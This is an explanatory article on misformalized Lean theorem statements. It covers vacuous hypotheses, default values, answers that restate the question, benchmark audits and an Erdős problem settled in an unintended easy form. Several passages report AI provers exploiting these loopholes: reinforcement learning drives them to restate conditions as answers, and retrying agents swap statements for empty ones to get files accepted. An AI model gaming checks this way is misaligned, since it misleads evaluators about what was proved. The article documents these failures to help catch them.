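# Misformalized statements and vacuous machine proofs of informally posed conjectures

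## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves open

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. The user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program either confirms that every step follows from the rules of its logic or rejects the proof. AI developers have adopted these programs because their systems now produce more proofs than people can read. The check covers only the theorem as written in the formal language, not whether that theorem matches the question its author had in mind. If the two differ, the program can accept a correct proof that leaves the intended question unanswered.

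### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Most recent work of this sort uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. The Lean FRO (Focused Research Organization), a non-profit that de Moura founded with Sebastian Ullrich, develops Lean. According to its *About* page, the current major version, Lean 4, came out in September 2023.

Lean users rarely write a proof out in full. They give short commands called tactics, such as "simplify this expression" or "split into cases", and each tactic generates a piece of a fully detailed proof. The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks these detailed proofs, and Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* explains that it does nothing else. A faulty tactic may generate a faulty proof, but the kernel then rejects it, so nobody has to trust the tactics or the AI system that chose them. Programmers have also written independent kernels.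 Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a public comparison of such checkers, lists several that accept the whole of Lean's main library, an export of 112 million lines. The fastest takes about a minute.

That library is Mathlib, which contains definitions (prime number, group, continuous function) and theorems about them. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, and 770 contributors. Anyone who states a new problem in Lean normally builds on these definitions, so the meaning of a two-line statement can depend on a lot of text outside it.

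### Reading a formal statement

A formal statement is a theorem statement in a language that a proof assistant can check. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, makes a convenient specimen:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h₁ : 2 < n) (h₂ : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  sorry
```

The name "goldbach" has no mathematical content. "(n : ℕ)" means "let n be a natural number", and in Lean the natural numbers start at 0. "(h₁ : 2 < n)" means "assume that 2 is less than n", where h₁ is a label the proof can use to refer to the assumption, and "(h₂ : Even n)" adds the assumption that n is even. The colon at the end of the line separates the hypotheses from the conclusion. "∃ p q : ℕ" means "there exist natural numbers p and q", the comma means "such that", and "∧" means "and". So the conclusion is that there are primes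 p and q whose sum is n. The proof goes after ":= by".

In Lean, "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning and then treats the theorem as proved, which makes the placeholder useful for publishing unsolved problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and several academic partners, describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open research conjectures with "sorry" in place of a proof. A problem may have more than one gap. De Moura's slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* contain a toy challenge that leaves open both the value of a number called "large" and the proof that 37 is smaller than it. A solver fills in 38 and then proves the inequality.

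In Lean, "sorry" works through an axiom named sorryAx. An axiom is a statement that Lean takes as given, and Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is true or even consistent with the others. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* chapter demonstrates the danger by declaring a false statement as an axiom and deriving 2 = 5 from it in one line. sorryAx supplies a proof of any statement, so a finished proof must not depend on it.

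Lean's "#print axioms" command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For ordinary mathematics, at most three standard axioms should appear. These let the user treat two propositions that imply each other as equal, pick an element from any nonempty type, and treat related elements as equal after forming a quotient.

This audit does not cover assumptions inside the theorem itself, where even an absurd hypothesis is legitimate. In a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum (Pechersky and Rute, 2022), Pechersky posted a theorem with the hypothesis 1 = 2 and the conclusion 3 = 4, and Lean reported no axioms. When he instead "proved" 1 = 2 with the placeholder "sorry" and derived 3 = 4 from it, the placeholder appeared in the list of axioms. Both reports were correct. "If 1 = 2, then 3 = 4" is true because its hypothesis never holds (logicians call such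 a theorem vacuous).

### From an informal problem to a reported result

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) divides the route from a mathematical question to a published score into five steps.

1. Somebody poses an informal problem, in words and ordinary notation.
2. A person or an AI system translates it into a formal statement. When an AI system does this, the usual term is autoformalization.
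3. A prover, meaning an AI system that searches for formal proofs, receives the formal statement and produces a candidate proof.
4. The kernel accepts or rejects the candidate.
5. An evaluation program counts the accepted proofs, and its operators publish the total. For a single famous problem, they announce that the problem has fallen.

The kernel's guarantee applies to step 4. In the Goldbach example, it would establish that the formal text above has a proof. The English sentence about even numbers and primes is typically a comment above the theorem, and the kernel does not check comments.

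Errors can enter before the kernel has anything to check. One problem in ProverBench, one of the five Lean benchmarks that Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited, is to prove that the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. Substituting u turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, whose solutions have the form u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The source had swapped x and u, so even a perfect translation would have preserved the mistake. At step 2 the translator may choose the wrong kind of number or overlook a convention of the library. Lean assigns a result to every subtraction and division, even those that mathematics leaves undefined. Among the natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 and 2/0 are both 0. A formula can therefore look the same on paper and in Lean but mean something different. Steps 4 and 5 can also fail, for instance when a software bug lets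 a non-proof through, but in those cases the statement itself may be correct.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* chapter distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. It describes increasingly strict checks, from a tick mark in the editor to a tool named comparator. Comparator builds a suspect proof in a sealed environment, replays it through one or more kernels and confirms that the proved statement matches a trusted copy. Even with comparator, the manual lists human error in the trusted copy as a remaining risk. Lecture notes from MIT call this "specification risk" and assign it to the human user.

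In the largest case so far, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* recounts that he published about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any human could check, and that the Lean FRO declared full confidence in the proof a day later. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, all 175,187 modules compiled and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. The report adds that the Lean and Mathlib communities separately confirmed that the formal statement agrees with the accepted definition of the hypothesis. This step was necessary because kernel checking cannot establish that agreement. It was feasible because a person has to read only the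 statement and the definitions it depends on, not all 17 million lines.

The kernel also does not measure whether a theorem was worth proving. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, observes in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify 17 + 18 = 35 as readily as any other theorem. His remark is about mathematical taste, but it also applies when a translator accidentally turns a famous conjecture into a trivial statement.

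### Faithful and unfaithful statements

A formal statement is faithful if it captures the question the problem's author meant to ask, and a misformalization is a formal statement that does not. *Formal Conjectures* uses the word in nearly the same sense and includes cases in which the translator made no error but the informal text was defective. The ProverBench equation is one such case, because a Lean version that reproduces it exactly is still unfaithful.

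The effect of a misformalization depends on how the formal statement F relates to the intended statement I. The two may be equivalent, F may be weaker (I implies F, but F does not imply I), F may be stronger (F implies I, but I does not imply F), or neither may imply the other. Disproofs matter as much as proofs because provers often attempt both. *Formal Conjectures* words its yes-or-no questions so that a system can try to prove either the statement or its negation.

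Let I be Goldbach's conjecture, and suppose nobody knows whether it is true. Small edits to the Lean text above can produce all four relations.

| Relation of F to I | Made-up version of F | A proof of F | A disproof of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | For every k > 1, the number 2k is a sum of two primes | proves I | refutes I |
| F weaker | Every even n > 2 is a prime plus some natural number | leaves I open | refutes I |
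| F stronger | Every even n, including 0 and 2, is a sum of two primes | proves I | leaves I open |
| Neither | Every even n > 2 is the difference of two primes | leaves I open | leaves I open |

The equivalent version replaces n by 2k, and a proof or counterexample is easy to translate back. Lean still requires an explicit proof that the two versions are equivalent. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a less elementary example from topology, where an older benchmark spelled out the definition of a "perfect set" and a later edition used Mathlib's own term. Mathematicians move between the two without comment, but in Lean someone first has to prove that they agree. Such a proof relates two formal statements, but it cannot show that either one matches what the author meant, because the author's intention is not a Lean expression.

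The weaker version arises when the translator omits "q.Prime". It can be proved in one line by letting p be 2 and q be n − 2. The kernel would accept this proof, and the records would then contain a theorem named "goldbach" that has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture. Since I implies F, a counterexample to F would also disprove I, although no counterexample exists in this case. Weaker statements need not be trivial. "Every sufficiently large even number is a sum of two primes" is also weaker than I, but a proof of it would leave only finitely many cases to settle and would be a major result.

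The stronger version arises when the translator omits "2 < n". A prover can refute it with n = 0, because 0 is even and the smallest sum of two primes is 4, but this leaves Goldbach's conjecture open. *Formal Conjectures* records a real error of this kind in the formalization of a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The question is whether, given two sets A and B of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, some sum of a member of A and a member of B must be composite. Green meant this for large N, as readers in the field would understand, but the first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. At N = 1 both sets can only be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

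Dropping a hypothesis can only strengthen a statement, since the theorem then has to hold in more cases. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* confusingly lists missing hypotheses among the faults that weaken a statement. Its example is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that a vector space V is finite-dimensional. The Lean version claims more than the exercise does, so a proof of it would also settle the exercise. It is also true, because the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, guarantees that the complement the exercise needs exists in every dimension.

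Writing "p + n = q" instead of "p + q = n" when formalizing Goldbach's conjecture produces a statement about differences of primes. That statement is worth studying, but no known argument derives either one from the other, so even an excellent proof of it would answer a different question from Goldbach's.

In strict logic, any two true statements imply each other and a false statement implies everything, so calling F "weaker" or "stronger" than I would add no information once their truth values were known. The practical test is whether one can derive I from F by an argument that does not itself settle I.

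The table also shows why quick successes deserve suspicion. A weaker statement is generally easier to prove than the intended one, and a stronger statement is generally easier to disprove, but both results leave I open. A prover that tries to prove and disprove thousands of statements will therefore tend to succeed first on those that are weaker or stronger than intended. All of these departures occur in practice. *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 of its statements that found three that weakened the intended claim, four that nobody could prove as written and seven that had shifted to a somewhat different problem.

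### Why open conjectures are harder to state safely

*Formal Conjectures* describes it as "notoriously difficult" to formalize a problem correctly without also giving a formal proof. Writing the proof can expose errors in the statement. Suppose that a theorem has a textbook proof and the person formalizing it forgets a hypothesis. They get stuck at the step that uses it and go back to repair the statement. If they have weakened the conclusion instead, the Lean proof finishes early and leaves much of the textbook argument unused, which is easy to notice. And since the theorem is already known to be true, a disproof of the formal version can only mean that the formalization is wrong.

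These signals are missing for an open conjecture. There is no known proof with a step where a formalizer could get stuck, and no expected length that would make a short proof look suspicious. A disproof may be a real discovery, or it may only expose a mistake in the statement. Anyone can tell which it is when the counterexample is n = 0, but when it is an elaborate degenerate object, a specialist has to judge whether whoever posed the conjecture meant to exclude it.

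Solved problems differ from open ones only in degree. Of the 2,923 solved research problems in the collection, 1,234 have a known formal proof, so most of the statements have never been through this test either. *Formal Conjectures* is also a little optimistic in describing the risk for open problems as lasting until a full proof exists, because a proof of a weakened statement is a full proof too. Such a proof exposes the fault only if somebody compares it with the original question, so the maintainers inspect by hand any result that claims to settle an open conjecture.

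Stating a conjecture before anyone has a proof prevents people from fitting the statement to the proof. When OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in 2026, its Lean version used the statement already in the collection, with changes only to imports, labels and notation. However, a statement written in advance can still contain an honest mistake. The collection's maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover, across it to search for proofs and disproofs, and when they inspect the results, they mainly find misformalizations.

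## Vacuous and trivially provable statements

Some misformalized statements can be proved in one or two lines, however hard the intended question is. Only some of these are vacuous in the strict sense, though people often use the word for all of them.

A Lean theorem has the form "for all x of certain types, if H₁(x), …, Hₖ(x) hold, then C(x) holds". It is vacuous if no x satisfies all the hypotheses, or if the types contain no x. For example, "if 1 = 2, then 3 = 4" is vacuous because 1 = 2 is false, so it would remain true with any other conclusion. A theorem is therefore vacuous exactly when replacing its conclusion with False, Lean's name for a proposition that has no proof, leaves the theorem true.

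A theorem is trivially provable if a few steps prove it without addressing the difficulty of the intended question. The version of Goldbach's conjecture that omits "q.Prime" is trivially provable but not vacuous, since every even number above 2 satisfies its hypotheses. A vacuous theorem can also be hard to prove. An example is "if a, b and c are positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n > 2, then a = b". Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no such numbers exist, so the hypotheses never hold. But the case a = b is easy to rule out, so proving this statement would amount to proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

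Vacuity is a defect when the author assumed that the hypotheses could hold, but it is not always a mistake. In Lean, "no x has property H" unfolds to "if x has property H, then False", which is vacuous by design. Number theorists have also proved many results about odd perfect numbers without knowing whether any exist.

### Hypotheses that contradict each other

CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean, once contained a vacuous version of problem C6 from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The problem concerns a word W, infinite in both directions, made of the letters a and b. W is periodic, with minimal period N greater than 2ⁿ. A finite nonempty word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W. The task is to prove that at least n ubiquitous words exist.

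Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce the old Lean version and a proof that exploits it. With the proof condensed to one line, it looks like this:

```
theorem imosl_2011_c6 (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (n : ℕ+) (N : ℕ)
    (hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
    (hW : Function.Periodic W N)
    (hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N') :
    ∃ x : Fin n ↪ (Σ k, Fin k → Fin 2),
      (∀ i, (x i).1 ≠ 0) ∧ (∀ i, ubiquitous W (x i)) := by
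  exact (hW' 0 (Nat.zero_lt_of_lt hN) (fun z => by simp)).elim
```

W assigns one of two letters to every integer position. The hypothesis hW makes N a period, and hW' is meant to make N the smallest period by excluding every N' below N. The conclusion is that there are n different nonempty ubiquitous words.

Mathlib defines "W is periodic with period c" as W(z + c) = W(z) for every z. Every word has period 0 under this definition, because z + 0 = z. But N is greater than 2ⁿ and therefore positive, so hW' implies that 0 is not a period of W. The last line of the code derives this contradiction. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the proof does not use ubiquitous words at all.

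Mathematicians use "minimal period" to mean the smallest positive period, not 0. CombiBench has since corrected the statement by adding the condition 0 < N' to hW'. The corrected hypotheses are consistent, since for n = 1 the word that repeats aab has minimal period 3, which is greater than 2. A failed search for a contradiction proves much less than such an example, because the contradiction may just be hard to find.

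Each hypothesis of the faulty version looks reasonable on its own. The same is true of an inequality that Ammanamanchi and colleagues quote, about positive numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ with the convention that aₙ₊₁ means a₁. The convention is just shorthand that lets a sum run around the cycle. The Lean version has a list of n + 1 numbers and requires both that the whole list increase strictly and that its last entry equal its first, which is impossible for any list with two or more entries.

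### Default values

Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input of its type, so Lean gives undefined operations arbitrary results, called default values.

| Expression | Result in Lean |
|---|---|
| 2 − 3 among the natural numbers | 0 |
| a / 0 and the inverse of 0 | 0 |
| remainder of n on division by 0 | n |
| square root of a negative real number | 0 |
| log 0 | 0 |
| log x for negative x | log(−x) |

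These conventions are easy to misremember, as the last row shows. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list 0 as the logarithm of every negative number. In Mathlib, −1 is the only negative number whose logarithm is 0, and the equation log x = 0 has three solutions, 1, −1 and 0.

Default values are harmless inside the library, where a theorem such as a / b · b = a includes the hypothesis that b is not 0. They cause trouble when somebody states a new problem and omits a condition that is implicit in paper notation. The effect on the statement varies widely.

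Often the statement becomes false. One olympiad problem is to find all positive integers k and n for which 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ divides k⁴ + n². The answer is k = 2 and n = 4, since 49 − 81 = −32 and 16 + 16 = 32. In Lean's natural numbers, however, 49 − 81 is 0, which does not divide 32, so this pair is not a solution and the Lean version of the statement is false.

In a problem from FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 Lean statements, truncated subtraction reverses a set inclusion. M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. With ordinary subtraction, M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so M is a proper subset of N, as the theorem asserts. In Lean, b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3, so N loses the values 1 and 2 and becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, a proper subset of M.

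The error may also be in the textbook. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN-GAP*, describe a case from formalizing the exercises in Dummit and Foote's *Abstract Algebra*. Part of one exercise is to show, for an odd prime p and a positive integer n, that 1 + p raised to the power p^(n−2) does not leave remainder 1 on division by pⁿ. For n = 1 the exponent would be 1/p, which is not a whole number, so the book should have required n ≥ 2. Lean computes 1 − 2 as 0, so the exponent becomes p⁰ = 1, and 1 + p leaves remainder 1 on division by p. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, disproved the statement with n = 1 and p = 3.

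Whole-number division rounds down, which is not strictly a default value but traps translators in the same way. It can make a hard problem easy. Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every n ≥ 2 the fraction 4/n is a sum of three fractions 1/x + 1/y + 1/z with positive whole x, y and z. A careless translator might write:

```
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
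      4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z := by
  sorry
```

All the numbers here are natural numbers, so division rounds down and the left side is 0 for n ≥ 5. Setting x, y and z to 2 makes the right side 0 too. That leaves n = 2, 3 and 4, which can be checked by hand.

Suppose the translator uses rational numbers instead but forgets to require that x, y and z are positive. Since 1/0 is 0, a solver may now use fewer than three fractions. This doesn't substantially change the problem, because 1/a equals 1/(a+1) + 1/(a(a+1)), so a solver can split fractions this way until there are three.

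Lean defines the square root of a negative number as 0, which can also be harmless. A problem from the 1962 IMO concerns the inequality √(√(3 − x) − √(x + 1)) > 1/2. Harmonic's Lean version adds the hypothesis that the difference under the outer root is not negative. This hypothesis is redundant because 0 is not greater than 1/2. If the inequality were reversed, the hypothesis would be needed to stop every x between 1 and 3 from becoming a solution.

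Natural numbers that start at 0 can even produce a vacuous theorem. Another FormalMath problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d add up to 2ⁿ when d runs over the divisors of n. The task is to show that n divides aₙ. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the Lean version does not exclude n = 0:

```
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
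    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  intro n
  exact absurd (ha 0) (by simp)
```

Every positive integer divides 0, but Mathlib's list of divisors is always finite, and for 0 it is empty. At n = 0 the hypothesis therefore becomes 0 = 1, which no sequence satisfies. The last line of the proof uses this one case to prove the theorem for all n.

### Slips inside a definition

A mistake in a definition affects every theorem that uses it, and the effect depends on where the defined term occurs. Two definitions that *Formal Conjectures* records as corrected are examples.

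The first version of "all coefficients of the polynomial f are odd" was:

```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The index i runs over all natural numbers, including those above the degree of f, where Mathlib's coefficient function returns 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial meets the definition. Any theorem that assumes odd coefficients is therefore vacuous. The statement that some polynomial with odd coefficients exists is false, and any statement that no such polynomial has a given property is trivially true. The corrected definition restricts i to values up to the degree of f.

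For a group with a finite set of generators, the growth function counts the elements that can be written as a product of at most n generators and their inverses. The group has polynomial growth if this count is at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. The first Lean version required this inequality for every natural number n, including 0. At n = 0 the count is 1, because the empty product is the identity element, but the bound is 0 if d is at least 1. The inequality can therefore hold only if d = 0 (Lean, like most mathematicians, takes 0⁰ to be 1). The count is then at most C for every n, so the group is finite.

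The faulty definition therefore describes finite groups. Some groups satisfy it and it isn't obviously wrong, but it makes some theorems easy and others false. Gromov's theorem says that a finitely generated group has polynomial growth exactly when it has a nilpotent subgroup of finite index. (Nilpotent groups are, roughly, those that are close to commutative.) Under the faulty definition, the deep direction of the theorem becomes trivial, because the one-element subgroup of a finite group is nilpotent and has finite index. The other direction becomes false, and the integers under addition are a counterexample. The integers would also be an easy example of a group whose growth is neither polynomial nor exponential, although finding a real one took considerable effort. The correction was to require n > 0.

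### Answers that restate the question

Many problems require an answer as well as a proof, such as finding all x with P(x) or deciding whether P is true. A Lean theorem is an assertion, so the translator has to turn the question into one.

One option is to write the answer into the theorem. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5 an exercise on the orders of the elements of ℤ/12ℤ, its Lean version listed the orders (1 for the element 0, 12 for the element 1, and so on), so the prover only had to verify them. Several benchmarks do the same. This prevents a prover from restating the question as its answer, but it no longer tests whether a system can find the answer, and a translator without a solution has to guess it.

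AI systems often guess the answer when they translate a question into a theorem. In *SAGE*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 300 competition problems, nearly all of them questions, without access to the solutions. A system that drafted each theorem in a single pass and then repaired it put guessed answers into 70.9% of its theorems. The team's own system, which works in several stages and is told not to guess, did so in 2.7% of cases. Of the single-pass drafts that a judge rejected, 80.6% were mathematically false.

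The alternative that Hirtz and colleagues favour when no solution is available is to assert that an answer exists. This invites two shortcuts, which they demonstrate:

```
theorem find_all :
    ∃ S : Set ℝ, ∀ x, x ∈ S ↔ x ^ 2 - 4 = 0 := by
  exact ⟨{x | x ^ 2 - 4 = 0}, fun x => Iff.rfl⟩

theorem yes_or_no :
    (∃ n : ℤ, n ^ 2 + 1 = 0) ∨ ¬ (∃ n : ℤ, n ^ 2 + 1 = 0) := by
  exact Classical.em _
```

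The expected answer to the first problem is {2, −2}. The proof uses "the set of x with x² − 4 = 0", which satisfies the requirement by definition, and the same approach would work for any other equation. In the second case, the translator did not know whether the answer was yes or no and wrote "P or not P". The law of the excluded middle, Classical.em in Lean, proves this for every P without determining whether P is true. Both theorems are trivially provable, but neither is vacuous, because neither has a hypothesis. Even when no such trick is available, proving that an answer exists may not answer the question. An argument from general principles may show that a largest area exists without indicating its value.

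### A separate definition for the answer

*Formal Conjectures* handles such problems by giving the answer a definition of its own. "What is the smallest n such that P(n)?" becomes:

```
def smallest_n.answer : ℕ := sorry

@[question value]
theorem smallest_n : IsLeast {n : ℕ | P n} smallest_n.answer := by
  sorry
```

A solver must replace both placeholders, the first with a number and the second with a proof that this number is the least one satisfying P. The tag "@[question value]" marks the theorem as a question. This arrangement shows which part is the answer, so an evaluator can hide a known answer by restoring the first "sorry" without altering the theorem. The arrangement also fixes the answer's type in advance. If the problem were "1 / 2 * 2 = sorry", Lean would accept either the natural number 0 or the rational number 1, because the type of the right side determines how Lean interprets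 the left. If a definition declares the answer to be a rational number, Lean accepts only 1.

Yes-or-no questions in the collection have no separate definition. The theorem is P, and the solver must commit to one side, so "P or not P" never arises. An earlier design used the form "answer ↔ P", where the solver was supposed to fill in True or False but could have filled in P itself. The maintainers said they changed the design for compatibility with outside checking tools and because of mistakes about the scope of quantifiers. For example, one old question asked whether some group has a certain kind of covering, but the Lean version introduced the group before the "↔", so a single answer had to be right for every group.

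Even when a solver must supply the answer as a definition, the definition can restate the question. In the example above, a solver could define the answer as "the least element of the set of n with P(n)", using an existing Mathlib function. The proof then needs only some n that satisfies P, however large. Lee and colleagues found the same loophole in their version of the ℤ/12ℤ exercise, which leaves the twelve orders blank. A solver can define the order of i as "the order of i" and complete the exercise with a two-word proof.

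The loophole matters most when developers train provers by rewarding accepted proofs. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, note that Lean accepts "the x with x² = 4" as an answer to "find all x with x² = 4", and that reinforcement learning leads provers to exploit this. Their own prover chooses among candidate answers from another model. It may propose a new answer only if all the candidates are integers or finite decimals, and the new answer must then be one too. This keeps new answers from repeating the problem's condition, but it also means the prover may never propose a new set, formula or function.

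Hirtz and colleagues suggest using the answer's type to rule out trivial answers. A problem would ask for a finite list of solutions instead of a set, since Lean does not accept "the x with P(x)" as a list. They acknowledge that this suits only problems with finitely many solutions. It is also less secure than they claim, because a solver can prove that the solution set is finite and then apply Mathlib's function that turns any finite set into a list, without ever stating what the solutions are. For yes-or-no questions, they propose a type whose elements contain either a proof of P or a proof of its negation, but the axiom of choice supplies such an element for every P. They warn of this for one variant, but it affects the others too. An evaluator could forbid the axiom, but much of Mathlib depends on it, including the theory of real numbers.

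Lean cannot close the loophole by itself because {2, −2} and {x | x² − 4 = 0} are the same set, and Lean can prove them equal. They differ only in how the solver wrote the answer, so no additional condition on the set could accept one and reject the other.

A rule about an answer's wording helps in simple cases, and Lee and colleagues wrote a Python script that checks each submitted answer against requirements set for that problem. But no general rule correctly separates acceptable answers from trivial ones. For example, the classical answer to the question of which primes are sums of two squares is "2 and the primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4". A ban on describing a set by a condition would exclude this answer, which is acceptable because its condition is simpler and easier to check than the original one. *Formal Conjectures* assigns such judgments to mathematicians, or to AI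 systems capable of mathematical reasoning.

### Conclusions without content

The crudest failure is a theorem whose conclusion is True, which Lean can prove in one step regardless of the theorem's name or the comment above it. An existence claim can be similarly empty, as in "there is an x such that True" or "there is an x such that x = x", since any x satisfies these conditions.

Lee and colleagues looked for such statements in the output of five AI models. They gave each model one attempt at translating each of the 1,966 exercises in Dummit and Foote's book, then searched the resulting declarations for eleven suspicious patterns. The table merges their categories for missing definitions and leftover placeholder text.

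| Pattern | GPT-5 | Gemma4-31B | Goedel-Formalizer-V2 | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion is True | 12 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 85 |
| Conclusion is True, with finished proof | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| Concept defined as True | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty existence claim | 54 | 6 | 66 | 27 | 2 |
| Conclusion is "P or not P" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypothesis replaced by True | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
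| Answer left as a free variable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Missing definition or placeholder text | 0 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Declarations searched | 4,679 | 3,858 | 2,334 | 3,340 | 2,009 |
| Share with at least one pattern | 1.9% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 4.6% |

When DeepSeek-R1 failed, it mostly used True as the conclusion, while GPT-5 and Goedel-Formalizer-V2, a model trained specifically for formalization, produced empty existence claims. GPT-5 also defined a concept as True in 14 cases. These are harder to spot because the theorem mentions the right concept and looks complete, so a reader has to open the definition to see that everything satisfies it.

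Lee and colleagues describe two of the patterns as trivially true when they usually are not. Replacing a hypothesis with True removes it, so "if X then Y" becomes Y, which is a stronger claim and quite possibly false. Leaving the answer as a free variable gives a theorem of the form "for every proposition A, the matrix M belongs to the set B if and only if A". This is false because it would have to hold both when A is true and when A is false.

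The low percentages in the last row undercount the problem, because the search matches only fixed wordings. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same models' files by their meaning, it labelled 20.2% of DeepSeek-R1's files vacuous, 5.3% of Goedel-Formalizer-V2's and 2.2% of GPT-5's. It applied the label loosely, to True conclusions as well as impossible hypotheses, and no expert has calibrated its verdicts. Codex, an agent built on GPT-5 that retries until Lean accepts the file, reached 4.6%. It also produced more faithful translations than GPT-5 alone, so retrying did not simply make the output worse. But retrying rewards any change that gets a file accepted, including replacing the statement with an empty one.

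An existence claim can also become trivial to prove when its formalization omits conditions. One exercise is to prove that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p.) The Lean version that Ammanamanchi and colleagues quote does not require p to be prime or to divide 312. A solver can therefore choose p = 1, which gives the subgroup containing only the identity, and that subgroup is always normal. The intended proof takes p = 13 and counts the possible subgroups.

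## Open problems settled in a form nobody intended

If a prover exploits an error in the formal statement of a textbook exercise, a benchmark score rises slightly, but if the statement is of an open problem, somebody may announce a discovery. Most of the documented cases involve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left more than a thousand of them in papers and problem collections. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website that gathers these problems, and *Formal Conjectures* takes 827 of its open statements, about half, from the site. Someone formalizing an Erdős problem in Lean therefore often works from Bloom's entry, which is itself based on one or more papers that sometimes disagree with each other.

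### Erdős Problem 124

Problem 124 is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers of chosen bases, using each power of each base at most once. With bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, 12 is 3 + 9, and also 1 + 4 + 7. The question is whether such sums reach every sufficiently large whole number whenever the fractions 1/(d − 1), taken over all the bases d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

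Erdős published two versions. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li. It excludes the power d⁰ = 1, and more generally lets one discard the first few powers of every base, but it requires that the bases have no common factor. The easier one appeared in two problem collections in 1997. It allows the number 1 as a power of every base and says nothing about common factors. In Lean, the easier version might look like this:

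```
theorem easy_124 (r : ℕ) (d : Fin r → ℕ) (hd : ∀ i, 3 ≤ d i)
    (h : 1 ≤ ∑ i, (1 : ℚ) / (d i - 1)) (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ a : Fin r → ℕ, (∀ i, Nat.digits (d i) (a i) ⊆ [0, 1]) ∧
      n = ∑ i, a i := by
  sorry
```

The theorem splits n into r parts, one for each of the r bases. The i-th part has only the digits 0 and 1 in base d_i, so it is a sum of distinct powers of d_i. Although the theorem covers every n, not just large ones, it is easy to prove.

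The proof lists all the powers in increasing order, keeping repeats, and applies a known result, Brown's criterion. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. By Brown's criterion, sums of distinct entries reach every positive whole number if the list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1. For any entry x and any base d, let dᵐ be the first power of d that is not below x. The powers of d below x add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So x exceeds the sum of the earlier entries by at most 1, as the criterion requires.

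Without the number 1, each base contributes 1 less to that sum. With three bases, the guarantee falls short by 3, so the criterion no longer applies. Sums of the remaining powers of 3, 4 and 7 cannot equal 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 or 15, among other numbers, and the harder question is whether only finitely many numbers are missed.

In late November 2025 Boris Alexeev, a mathematician, gave the Lean statement of Erdős problem 124 from *Formal Conjectures* to Harmonic's prover Aristotle, which found a proof within hours. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, Nguyễn (2025) relayed the news that Aristotle had done this "all by itself" and asked whether it was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm the Lean statement, because there seemed to be an issue with it. He also asked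 whether the literature already contained a solution.

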